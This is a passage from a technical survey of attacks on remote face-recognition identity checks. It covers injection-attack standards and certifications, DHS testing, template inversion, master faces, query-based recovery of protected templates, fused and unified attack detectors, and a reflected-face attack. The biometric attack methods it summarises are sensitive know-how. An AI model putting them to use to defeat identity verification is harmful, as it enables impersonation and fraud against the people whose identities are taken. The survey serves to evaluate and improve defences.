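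The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one and is late. In early 2025, Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reported that a stable draft was expected by January 2026. Comments on the first working draft closed in June 2025, and a year later the catalogue entry for ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still showed that stage. The experts quoted in July 2026 expected the standard to score attacks by difficulty. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, has been approved but not finished, and will cover how to test and report deepfake detection.

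NIST's guidelines have been final since July 2025. They set numerical limits for several parts of a remote check:

| Part of the check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Face matching, false match rate | 0.01% |
| Face matching, false non-match rate | 1% |
| Impersonation by presentation attack (IAPAR) | below 7% |
| Forged documents accepted by automated checks | 10% |
| Injected or forged media | none |

NIST also names the ISO/IEC test that products must follow for PAD, but it names no test for injection. Two services can therefore both meet its injection requirements while one misses far more attacks than the other. Detecting injection also doesn't help against an attacker who puts their own portrait on a forged document, because they can show a real face to a real camera.

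### Certificates without a count

Laboratories have begun to certify products against these attacks. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that one vendor's product blocked every attempt in October 2026. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that the company's product blocked every attempt in 40 days of independent testing, which included the high level of CEN/TS 18099, and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Neither announcement gives the number of attacks tried.

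Without that number, nobody can put a statistical limit on the miss rate. By the 3/n rule used earlier for PAD, 100 independent attacks without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3%, and 1,000 with one as high as 0.3%. The count can also mislead, because 500 videos sent by one blocked method are little more than a single test of that method. A useful certificate would state how many methods the laboratory tried, with how many kinds of fake, and whether any method got a video as far as the content checks.

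In a post about the European test, iProov (2025) writes that "no injection attack method was successfully established during testing". This is good evidence that the product can block video injected by the methods tried. But if no video got in, the test provides little evidence of whether the product would recognise a deepfake injected by a method the laboratory had missed.

The 40 days show a serious effort, and a false-rejection rate makes the result more informative than a pass alone. But at that rate, about 1,300 of every 100,000 honest applicants would have to try again or use another route.

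### The DHS tests move on to deepfakes

The DHS tests are more independent than a certificate that a vendor pays for. The DHS Remote Identity Validation Rally tested each part of a remote check separately. In selfie matching, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems failed at the earlier step of cropping the portrait from the document. Biometric Update ranks PAD well behind matching but ahead of document validation, whose results it calls soberingly poor.

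The PAD results described earlier concern objects in front of a camera. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* lists photographs, displays and face masks among the attacks. Those results do not measure how the same products would handle an injected video, and a system with a perfect PAD score may not check whether its images come from the camera.

DHS announced an extension of its RIVR testing programme in September 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the programme will now explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. The programme opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for sharing deepfake data.

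If DHS gives vendors a set of video files, their software can judge only the content of the videos, because no phone or camera is involved. The test would not cover attestation, signed capture or light challenges. To test those, DHS would have to run complete products on real devices and let a team try to insert the videos. Testing with files would still be valuable, because it would measure error rates on material the vendors had not chosen.

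### Growth figures and missing cases

Vendors often describe the threat in terms of large percentage increases. Carta cites iProov's figure of a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024 and the research firm Gartner's figure of a 200% increase in 2023. The market report behind Biometric Update's July article forecasts more than four billion attacks by 2028.

Such figures are weak evidence of how much fraud occurs. A rise of 783% could be from 10 attacks to 88 or from 100,000 to 883,000. The companies that publish the figures also sell defences against these attacks, and each counts only the attacks it detects among its own customers. If a company's customers run twice as many checks and its detector finds 60% of attacks instead of 30%, the count rises by 300% even though the number of attacks per check has not changed. One person with a script can also add thousands of attempts, nearly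 all of which fail.

Detailed accounts of individual attacks from 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence, but few are public. Carta calls the threat a reality, citing the growth figures rather than cases. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video of the person on a stolen driver's licence, but as an illustration, not a record of an incident. Daon mentions fake video interviews and consumer scams among current uses of deepfakes, but these deceive people and need not involve a face matcher. The available evidence therefore shows that injection is feasible and that vendors see attempts, but not how often it succeeds.

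Successful attacks are hard to count because each one looks like an ordinary new customer in the bank's records. The person being impersonated is often the first to notice. NIST requires services to notify people at a validated address or phone number after a successful identity check, and to explain how to dispute it. The number of disputes per 100,000 completed checks would be a better measure of successful impersonation than any count of blocked attempts, though it would miss accounts opened for people who do not exist.

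## Faces built to match a stored template or many people

Most impersonation attacks start from a picture of the victim. An attacker who has only a stolen template can use template inversion, which turns the embedding (a list of numbers representing a face) back into a face image that matches it. An attacker who knows nothing about the account owners can try a master face, a single image meant to match many unrelated people. In both cases the attacker still has to show the image to a camera or inject it in place of the camera's output.

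### From a list of numbers to a face

Operators often treat embeddings as harmless. According to *DiffMI* (2025), many store them unencrypted, and many commercial services expose embeddings or similarity scores through their APIs.

An embedding does not determine one picture, because many different pictures produce nearly the same list of numbers. An attacker needs to find only one of them. Let t be the stolen embedding, f the recognition network, and G a generator that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker looks for the z that solves

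maximise S(f(G(z)), t)

where S is the cosine similarity. Some methods search for z separately for each template. Others train a network to convert any t directly into a suitable z.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, trained such a network on a public collection of photographs to reduce the difference between each photograph and its reconstruction, in both pixels and embeddings. A critic network kept z within the range from which the generator produces plausible faces. Against an ArcFace system at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the full method succeeded in 86.8% of attempts on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Training without the pixel difference lowered the rate to 80.7%, without the embedding difference to 0.07%, and without the critic to 0.02%.

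They also tested the faces reconstructed from ArcFace templates on four other matchers, each set to an FMR of 0.1%. In the last column, the attacker can obtain ArcFace templates for any photograph but does not know ArcFace's weights, so uses ElasticFace's weights for training instead.

| Target matcher | Genuine photographs accepted | Reconstructions accepted, ArcFace weights known | Reconstructions accepted, ArcFace weights unknown |
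|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.4% | 86.8% | 77.2% |
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 74.2% | 68.1% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 36.6% | 28.5% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 36.4% | 28.9% |

The matchers that accepted the fewest reconstructions also rejected the most genuine photographs, so their resistance comes partly from poor accuracy. On MOBIO, a collection recorded with mobile devices, the rate with known weights was 92.4% for ArcFace and 70.5% to 81.9% for the others.

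These tests fed the images in digitally and included no presentation attack detection (PAD). An official might also notice differences that a matcher misses. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that the match depended mainly on the eyes, nose and mouth, and that templates seemed to record little about hair or overall face shape. Some reconstructions of elderly and dark-skinned people failed badly, which the researchers attribute to biases in the training data.

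In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), the same two researchers also rebuilt faces in three dimensions. Searching for the best camera position and other viewing parameters raised the success rate by up to 17.14%.

### The enrolled photograph or another one

A face reconstructed from a stolen template should match the photograph the template was made from more easily than other pictures of the same person. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) therefore tests the two cases separately. The first represents an attack on the system that leaked the template, and the second an attack on another system, where the victim probably enrolled with a different picture.

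*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) compared its method with the 2023 one on both tests. At an FMR of 0.1%, faces from the 2023 method matched the original photograph 99.8% of the time but other photographs only 69.8% of the time. The new method builds the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately, then combines them. Its faces matched other photographs 95.1% of the time on ArcFace and 94.1% on ElasticFace, which was not used in its training.

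On AgeDB, which has large differences in age, those two rates fell to 33.0% and 24.9%. Part of the fall comes from ageing rather than poor reconstruction, because even genuine photographs taken many years apart match less reliably. Shen and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the leaking network's weights or gradients. But their training reduces the difference between embeddings from that network, which normally requires its gradients. The results may therefore assume more access than Shen and colleagues state.

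### Templates from an unfamiliar network

An attacker may not know which network produced a stolen template, and two equally accurate networks can arrange the same people quite differently. Suppose one network's embeddings were those of another, all turned by the same rotation R. Every similarity would stay the same, because

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

Both networks would recognise people equally well, but an inverter trained on one would turn the other's templates into the wrong faces.

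In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier inverters, trained on ArcFace, on templates from six networks not used in their training. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the reconstructions matched the original photograph about 0.1% of the time, no more often than a stranger's face would.

Their own inverter combines five smaller ones, each trained on templates from a different network. Another network estimates which of the five sets of templates a new template most resembles and weights the inverters' outputs accordingly. On the six unfamiliar networks, the reconstructions matched the original photograph 25% to 37% of the time and other photographs of the person 15% to 17%. Keeping the choice of network secret therefore still lowers the attacker's success, but no longer to chance.

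### Transforming the template

An operator can apply a secret rotation to embeddings and compare the rotated versions. *SlerpFace* (2024) uses rotation to make a generator lose the person's identity while keeping the differences needed for matching. If the templates leak, the operator can reissue them with a new rotation.

A fixed rotation alone is weak protection, because an attacker who obtains 512 independent pairs of ordinary and rotated embeddings can calculate R and undo it. Other schemes therefore discard information. *MLP-Hash* (Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2022) passes each embedding through a network with random weights specific to the user, then reduces every output to one of two values. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 might both become 1, so an attacker who sees the 1 cannot tell which output produced it.

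Such a scheme has to discard enough information to prevent reconstruction but keep enough to recognise people. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report accuracy competitive with earlier methods of the same kind. But if the user's secret weights leak along with the template, an attacker could in principle search for a face that produces the same string of values. Researchers are still strengthening these schemes. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026), for example, is an attempt to make another scheme's templates harder to invert.

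### Encrypted templates and repeated guesses

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare templates without decrypting them. It preserves accuracy better than discarding information does, but the protection depends on who holds the key. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, point out that an intruder who breaks into a server holding both the templates and the key can decrypt the templates. If only the capture device holds the key, breaking into the server does not reveal them.

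The system's answers can still reveal them. If every embedding has length 1, submitting a known embedding q against a hidden template t returns

S = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + q₅₁₂t₅₁₂

Each query gives one linear equation in the template's 512 unknown values, so 512 independent queries determine the whole template. If the hidden template were only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) would return 0.6 and the query (0, 1) would return 0.8.

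Newer systems return only "accept" or "reject". That slows the attack without preventing it. Rahimi and colleagues first look for any embedding that the system accepts, then search between accepted and rejected embeddings for the boundary. At the boundary the similarity equals the threshold, which gives the same kind of equation as a score. For cosine similarity, the expected number of queries is

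N = 1/FMR + 512P

where P is the number of steps used to locate each boundary point. With an FMR of 0.1% and P set to 20, this comes to 1,000 + 10,240 = 11,240. Faces generated from the recovered templates passed the system more than 98% of the time. In a follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), the same researchers used knowledge of what real face embeddings look like to reduce the number of queries by more than 80%.

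Even after a reduction of that size, the attack in this example needs thousands of attempts, many of which are rejected. Locking the account after five failures would stop it. The attacker also has to submit chosen embeddings rather than pictures, which requires control of the capture device or its software. Encryption therefore works best together with limits on attempts and protection against injection.

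### Searching for a master face

A master face is built to match many people, so making one requires no stolen template. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, produced the first master faces by searching the latent space of a face generator. This space contains every list of numbers z that the generator accepts, and each list gives a different face.

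An evolutionary algorithm can search for one face that resembles many people. It generates a group of faces, compares each with a collection of photographs of different people, and uses the scores to choose the next group. After many rounds, the faces converge on one that resembles a large part of the collection. Nguyen and colleagues scored each face by its average similarity to the collection. Counting matches would not have guided the search at the start, when a face may match nobody.

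Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, did count matches. They trained a second network during the search to predict which candidates were worth testing:

maximise over z the number of people i with S(f(G(z)), f(xᵢ)) above the threshold

Here xᵢ is the photograph of person i. For Dlib, a matcher that measures distance instead of cosine similarity, the researchers also tried a shortcut, grouping the embeddings of 5,749 people into nine clusters. The nine central points matched 91.6% of the people. They then trained a network to turn those points into pictures, but the best picture matched only about 2% of the people, and Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine. A point in embedding space can match many people without corresponding to a usable face image, so the researchers searched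 among generated faces.

### How many strangers an ordinary face matches

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, an ordinary face should match about 10 of 10,000 strangers. To count as a master face, a face has to match more than that at the same threshold.

A face built to match many people also has to match more of them than an ordinary face could by luck. If matches were independent, the number of matches would typically vary by about three from one face to another, and the luckiest of 100,000 ordinary faces would match about 26 people. Tested on 10,000 new people, that same face would match only about 10. A fair test therefore counts matches only among people who were not used in the search.

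Shmelkin and colleagues ran the search on 4,038 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and tested the result on 1,711 others. With the FMR set to about 0.1%, a single face matched 16.6% of the test group on FaceNet and 17.6% on SphereFace, more than 160 times the baseline. On Dlib, a single face matched 21.6%, but the researchers used Dlib's recommended threshold instead of setting the FMR, so the 0.1% baseline may not apply.

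Even a random search, without any evolution, found faces that matched 9.9% of the test group on FaceNet and 6.8% on SphereFace. These networks evidently place many people in the same part of the embedding space, so luck cannot explain the results. The master faces also tended to look old, and the researchers suggest that one older face could match much of the collection's large but fairly uniform group of white men over 60.

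With nine faces per matcher, coverage rose to between 43.8% and 63.9%, whereas nine ordinary faces would match about 0.9% of people at an FMR of 0.1%. However, the researchers tuned their sets of faces to the same people on whom they counted the matches, so coverage of new people might be lower.

The 2020 results need a different baseline because Nguyen and colleagues set each threshold where the matcher's two error rates were equal. They reported false match rates of 6% to 35%. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) puts the false match rates for ordinary faces at such thresholds at 1% to 3%. An attack with a rate of 6% is therefore only two to six times as successful as an ordinary face.

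### Old master faces on newer matchers

Terhörst and colleagues tested the images published by both groups on six newer matchers and three larger collections. The table shows their results converted to matches per 10,000 people.

| Test | Matched by one master face | Expected for an ordinary face |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, older matchers | 600 to 3,500 | 100 to 300 |
| Shmelkin and colleagues, FaceNet | 1,660 | 10 |
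| Shmelkin and colleagues, SphereFace | 1,760 | 10 |
| Terhörst and colleagues, six newer matchers | 1 to 31 | 10 |

The last row is close to the baseline, and its upper end, 31, is doubtful. It corresponds to a coverage of 0.31% at an FMR of 0.1%, but the paper gives only 0.19% for the same matcher and photographs at the looser FMR of 1%. A stricter threshold cannot accept more people, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The baseline is also above 10, because anyone with several photographs counted as matched if any one of them matched.

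The master faces did no better on Labeled Faces in the Wild, although both groups had used much of that collection in their searches. The attack therefore depended more on the matcher than on the people. The 2020 results had already suggested this, because no master face worked on a matcher trained on a different collection of photographs from the one used in the search.

Terhörst and colleagues also question whether a master face could work on a network that separates people well, because people clustered tightly enough to match one face might already match each other. That does not follow for large groups. If the 16.6% of people covered on FaceNet all matched each other, they would account for about 2.8% of all pairs, far more than an FMR of 0.1% allows. Most pairs in the group must therefore lie on different sides of the master face, too far apart to match each other.

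Geometry permits this. For n people whose embeddings have an average similarity of c to each other, the highest average similarity that one point can have to all of them is

s = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

The 16.6% is 284 people. With c = 0, meaning their embeddings were at right angles, s would be only 0.06, but with c = 0.06 it would be 0.25, just above the loosest ArcFace limit of 0.24. A very slight resemblance among them is enough in principle, though the attacker still needs a real image whose embedding lies at that point. This fits the hypothesis in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space.

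A network that spreads people evenly has no such areas. Terhörst and colleagues calculated the largest share of perfectly separated people that one face could match. In an example with a strict threshold, the share was 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. They estimate that it becomes negligible at 128 or more dimensions, but they extrapolated this from three to ten dimensions and recommend using it only as an order-of-magnitude guide. Real networks also do not separate people perfectly.

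The experiments show that old master faces do not transfer to newer matchers, but not what a new search aimed at one of those matchers would find. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) ran such searches on more recent networks and tested them on a more racially diverse collection. An attacker would need access to the matcher or a close copy of it to do the same. PAD and limits on attempts would still apply, although the 2021 study by Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues found that master faces generally kept their matches in simulated presentations to a camera.

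### Chosen people and strangers

A morph also matches more than one person, but its maker chooses those people and blends their features. With n = 2 and c = 0, the formula gives the similarity of 0.71 found earlier for an ideal morph. This is far enough above the threshold to allow for ageing and poor lighting, whereas a master face that covers hundreds of people may barely reach the threshold for many of them.

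Unlike a morph, a master face contains no particular person's features. One master face made in 2020 matched men and women of different races, and no guard would mistake most of them for the person in the picture. Master faces are therefore better suited to breaking into online accounts by guessing than to obtaining a passport for two accomplices to share.

Template inversion can also produce morphs. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) uses it to generate a face whose embedding is close to the midpoint between two chosen people's embeddings. The attack succeeded less often against matchers other than the one inverted, but still at a worrying rate. Like other wholly generated images, these morphs may contain no traces of blending.

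## Detecting several kinds of attack with one system

A remote identity check may run four detectors on the same applicant, one each for printed or displayed faces, injected video, face swaps, and morphs in the document portrait. Each has its own training data and threshold. Their false alarms add up, and an attack that fits none of the four categories may pass them all.

### The cost of four separate checks

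Suppose that each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants, and the system rejects anyone flagged by at least one. If the detectors make independent mistakes, the share of honest applicants rejected is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

or about 3,900 in every 100,000. Real detectors share some of their mistakes, since one dark, blurred selfie can trigger several alarms. If all four always flagged the same people, the total would stay at 1%.

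The operator can bring the total back to 1% by setting each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, but each detector then misses more attacks. In the earlier PAD example, where attacks scored four standard deviations above genuine pictures on average, lowering a detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.25% raises the share of attacks it misses from 4.7% to 11.6%. Adding a detector for a rare attack can therefore weaken the defence against common ones.

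Separate detectors also leave gaps, because each learns to tell genuine faces from one family of attacks and may give other attacks almost any score. PAD never examines an uploaded passport portrait, so it cannot find a face swap there. The morph detector does examine the portrait, but it may have been trained only on blends of two people. Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) that training detectors in isolation makes them more vulnerable to unknown attacks.

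### Combining PAD with the matcher

The system also has to combine the detectors' results with the matcher's. A matcher and a PAD program should disagree about two of the three kinds of people who come before the camera:

| Person | Matcher | PAD | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Stranger who makes no effort to deceive | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Attacker with a good likeness of the user | Accept | Reject | Reject |

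In decision-level fusion, each program applies its own threshold, and the system accepts only if both accept. In score-level fusion, the system combines the two scores, most simply by adding them, and applies one threshold to the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, a genuine user might get 0.8 for matching and 0.9 for PAD, a total of 1.7. A stranger might get 0.1 and 0.95, and an attacker 0.85 and 0.2, so both total 1.05. A threshold between 1.05 and 1.7 would accept the genuine user and reject the other two, but adding the scores also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other.

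Logistic regression learns from examples how much weight to give each score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bm + cq))

Here m is the matching score, q is the PAD score, and p is the estimated probability of a genuine user. Training determines the values of a, b and c. On a graph of m against q, the boundary between acceptance and rejection is a straight line. Adding terms for m², q² and mq allows the boundary to curve.

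*Anti-spoofing in Action* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2013) compared these methods on printed-photograph and screen attacks, using a dataset of 50 people. The table gives the results with the most effective of three PAD programs. The last column is the average of two error rates, the share of strangers accepted and the share of genuine users rejected.

| Fusion method | Attacks accepted | Average recognition error |
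|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 91.54% | 0.14% |
| Both must accept | 4.00% | 6.46% |
| Sum of scores | 3.62% | 7.79% |
| Logistic regression, straight boundary | 9.02% | 2.75% |
| Logistic regression, curved boundary | 13.67% | 1.48% |

The methods that stopped more attacks made more recognition errors. Averaging the rates of accepted strangers and rejected genuine users doesn't show which kind of error increased. When the matcher and PAD must both accept, the system can accept at most the 0.05% of strangers that the matcher accepted at its old threshold. An average of 6.46% therefore means that the system rejected almost 13% of genuine users, nearly all because of PAD.

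The curved boundary rejected only 1.82% of genuine users, but it accepted 1.14% of strangers, more than 20 times as many as the matcher alone. Chingovska and colleagues write that this method almost perfectly preserves recognition performance, but a border gate that may accept only 0.1% of strangers could not use it at the threshold that gave these results. The programs are old and better ones would make fewer errors, but a gate would still benefit from requiring both the matcher and PAD to accept, because adding PAD can then never raise the false match rate.

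Adding scores worked better in NIST's PAD test, where all the algorithms were meant to detect the same attacks. A matcher and a PAD program measure different things, which also makes it hard to build both into one network. A matcher should ignore whether a face is skin or paper, while PAD depends on that difference. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes an earlier network that performed poorly because it used the same features for both tasks. Its developers then took local detail for PAD from the middle layers and used only the last layer for recognition.

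### Training one detector on physical and digital attacks

A unified detector is one network trained on both physical and digital attacks, with one threshold and one false-alarm rate. Most studies measure it by the average classification error rate (ACER), which is the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates and is 50% for guessing.

A common benchmark is UniAttackData. According to *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025), it covers 1,800 people, two physical attacks (prints and screens) and 12 digital ones, half of them edits and half adversarial perturbations. Every person appears in every kind of attack, so a network cannot detect attacks by memorizing which people appear in them. In one test, researchers test the detector on known attacks with new people. In a harder one, described in *DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel,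 Feng and colleagues, 2026), they train it only on digital attacks and test it on physical ones, then do the reverse.

Liu and colleagues report that five detectors had an ACER of 0.5% to 5.9% on known attacks and 15.3% to 34.6% when the training data left out all physical or all digital attacks.

They also built a larger collection, UniAttackData+, with 2,875 people, 14 physical and 40 digital attack methods, and nearly 700,000 videos, of which 18,250 are genuine. The table compares their detector with eight others on UniAttackData+.

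| Attacks in the test | ACER, Liu and colleagues' detector | ACER, eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods, new people | 7.3% | 8.3% to 17.3% |
| New methods of known types | 14.3% | 15.2% to 43.1% |
| New types | 25.7% | 29.6% to 72.0% |

The last row shows results for detectors trained on flat physical attacks, edited faces and adversarial perturbations, then tested on three-dimensional masks and faces made by diffusion models. Even the best result is halfway between perfect detection and guessing. The detector that came second on known methods, with an error of 8.3%, had an error of 35.8% on new ones, so a good result on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle unfamiliar ones.

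Another experiment in the same paper tests the claim that separate training is worse. Liu and colleagues trained eight detectors both jointly and as separate versions for PAD and deepfakes, then tested them on five other collections. On average across those collections, joint training lowered the equal error rate of three detectors and raised that of the other five. Their own detector improved from 16.1% to 12.3%, while the general image model CLIP rose from 20.9% to 22.4%. On one PAD collection, adding deepfakes to the training data raised CLIP's error from 14.6% to 26.9%. Even when joint training raises the error rate, using one joint detector spares the operator a second set of false alarms.

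Prints and adversarial perturbations are hard to detect with one system because they have almost nothing in common except that neither is genuine. Gallin-Martel and colleagues therefore sort pictures inside the network. A small classifier first labels a picture as genuine, a physical attack or a digital attack, and another assigns a subtype, such as print or screen. Each label adds a learned set of numbers that steers the main network towards the relevant traces. During training, the software also turns some genuine pictures into artificial attacks by distorting their colours, adding moiré patterns or bending the face. They report higher accuracy on UniAttackData than earlier methods that also used text. Their scheme has no branch for attacks that are neither physical nor digital in the usual sense, so the network must label these as one or the other, or as genuine.

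Written descriptions can also help a detector learn. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, used a language model to describe the visible flaws in each training picture, such as a difference in skin tone between face and neck. They trained on 830,000 images of 2,000 people, made with ten attack methods, and tested on 201,453 images of other people, covering 30 methods. A detector trained on pictures alone had an ACER of 15.9%. Adding labels that only named the type of attack reduced it to 15.4%, and adding the detailed descriptions reduced it to 12.3%. Without the part of the training that links individual phrases to regions of the face, the ACER was 15.7%, so most of the benefit came from that part. The detector needs no text once it is in use.

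*UniShield* (2026) trains a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to sort attacks into six types. A correct label would let an operator respond differently to each type, for example by asking for another selfie after a suspected printed photo but blocking the device after a suspected deepfake.

### General-purpose models for PAD and morphs

The unified benchmarks above leave out morphs. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (August 2026) studied both PAD and morph detection in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*. They tested 16 multimodal language models and 30 vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a larger model. They trained a separate detector for each task, so the study shows whether one kind of model is a good starting point for both tasks, not whether a single detector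 can do both.

The experiments used four collections of presentation attacks, mostly prints and screens, and four collections of morphs. The table gives the ACER when the training pictures or the threshold came from a different collection than the test pictures. Of the encoders, it includes only the one with the best overall average.

| Approach | Presentation attacks | Morphs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an unmodified language model (InternVL3) for a score | 33.4% | 21.1% |
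| Fixed encoder with a simple classifier | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Encoder adjusted by low-rank adaptation | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| Language model adjusted for the task | 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Best specialised detector in the comparison | 22.9% | 12.9% |

Asking an ordinary chatbot model whether a face is genuine is not a usable defence, and several of the 16 models tested did no better than guessing. General models did better after small adjustments. For detecting morphs, 16 of the 30 adjusted encoders had a lower overall error than the best specialised detector. For detecting presentation attacks, five did.

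The adjusted encoder in the PAD column had an error of 0.4% on the collection it was trained on and about 50 times that on another collection. The adjusted language models were tested less strictly, because only their threshold had to come from another collection. The PAD version was trained on a single collection, where its error was 3.2%. On the other three, its error was between 8.3% and 26.6%, even with a threshold chosen for each collection.

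Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues warn against treating the low error rates for morphs as evidence of robustness to new morphing methods, because the people and cameras changed between collections but the methods stayed largely the same. They also did not test morphs that had been printed and scanned. For PAD, they held out whole collections rather than types of attack, and they used single frames, so the system could not use evidence from movement.

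The best starting point was not the same for both tasks. The encoder that did best on PAD when fixed ranked 26th of 30 after adjustment, and the one that ranked first after adjustment had ranked 14th when fixed. A developer who chose a model using the quick test with a fixed encoder would have chosen badly. Speed also matters at a busy gate. In one comparison, an encoder took about 2 milliseconds per picture, while the full language model took 515. The language model can explain its decision in words, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations were true.

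### A second face reflected in glass

A study from October 2026 tested an attack that fits none of the usual categories. In *Ghost Attack*, two researchers placed a sheet of glass between the camera and the subject so that it reflected a second face from a screen. Theatres have used this illusion, called Pepper's ghost, since the 19th century. The camera records a mixture:

captured image = (1 − R) · subject + R · reflected face

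R is the share of light that the glass reflects. Like a morph, the picture contains two people, but their light mixes before it reaches the camera. The glass only adds the light of one face to that of the other, whereas morphing software first moves the features of both faces to common positions.

The researchers filmed existing photographs of 100 people, each with reflections ranging from faint to strong, and took 8,482 frames from the videos. They conclude that the attack defeats the matcher, PAD and morph detection at the same time, but their measurements support only part of this conclusion.

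The claim about PAD is the weakest part because the tests involved no live people. Photographs on a laptop screen stood in for live subjects, and a face on a screen is itself a presentation attack that PAD should reject. Without any reflection, the three PAD models accepted 94.3%, 89.8% and 95.0% of these pictures as live. With the strongest reflection, they accepted 94.5%, 79.5% and 89.3%. The models were already failing to detect the laptop, and the reflection made two of them somewhat more likely to detect it. The researchers expect tests with people to support the same conclusions, but the tests with screen images are not enough to confirm this.

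The matching results are also weaker than the headline figure suggests. ArcFace wrongly accepted 32.75% of frames at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, but most of those matches were with a third person who was in neither picture. The table shows the outcomes separately.

| Matcher | Matched the target, FMR 5% | Matched a third person, FMR 5% | Matched both people in the picture, FMR 5% | Matched the target, FMR 1% |
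|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 0% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 0% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 0.39% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0.04% | 0% |

At an FMR of 5%, a stranger who makes no effort to impersonate the target matches about 5% of the time, so most of the figures in the second column are close to chance. The comparison is approximate because the researchers set the thresholds on other collections. The best evidence of impersonation is at an FMR of 1%, where 5.5% of frames matched the target with AdaFace and 7.3% with buffalo_l. At least one frame matched in 22 of the 100 videos with AdaFace and in 27 with buffalo_l. Averages over all frames may understate the attack, since many reflections were faint. But the study did not test the FMR of 0.1% used at border gates, and almost no frame matched both people,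 as a morph must do to be useful.

The reflection was more effective for evasion. Four of the matchers recognised every subject without the reflection, but with it they failed to recognise the subject in 38% to 44% of frames at an FMR of 5%.

The researchers trained four networks to detect morphs and tested them on the reflections and on 100 ordinary digital morphs. The table shows how many of each kind the networks missed at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

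| Network | Ordinary morphs missed | Reflection frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40% | 16.0% |
| ConvNeXT | 0% | 20.4% |
| EfficientNet | 0% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 61.2% |

The first network did better on reflections than on ordinary morphs. The last found no ordinary morphs, so its failure on reflections means little. The other two networks caught every ordinary morph, but one missed a fifth of the reflection frames and the other missed half. Some of those frames contained only a faint second face, but the result suggests that these two networks had learned to detect traces of morphing software more than the presence of two people.

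Separate detectors leave this kind of gap. A morph detector normally examines a submitted portrait, so a gate might never run one on its live capture. PAD trained on paper, screens and masks has no examples of a living face seen through a reflection. The study makes such a failure plausible but does not measure it. To measure it, researchers would have to film living people with and without the glass, run PAD that reliably rejects a laptop screen, and count the attempts that pass every check and match the target at the gate's own threshold.

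## How hard these attacks are to detect compared with morphs

Morphs are hard to detect because both contributors match the picture, the passport that carries it is genuine, the issuing office may have only one still image to examine, printing and scanning hide traces of morphing, and cases are rare. Other attacks share some of these difficulties, and a few pose difficulties that morphs don't.

### A false picture in a genuine passport

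The applicant gives their real name and resembles the picture, so the official at the application desk has no false identity to detect. The passport then issued is authentic except for the face in the photograph.

People often fail to notice morphs. *An Overview of Recent Advances in Assessing and Mitigating the Face Morphing Attack* (Makrushin and Wolf, 2018) cites a study in which 44 border guards compared morphs with photos of the people whose faces had been blended, and accepted about 75% as the same person. In the same study, 543 people who were not border guards accepted about 58%. In another study, 28 untrained people accepted 68% of morphs, while 42 coached people accepted 21%. Many of the morphs had visible faults, so coaching would probably help less with cleaner ones.

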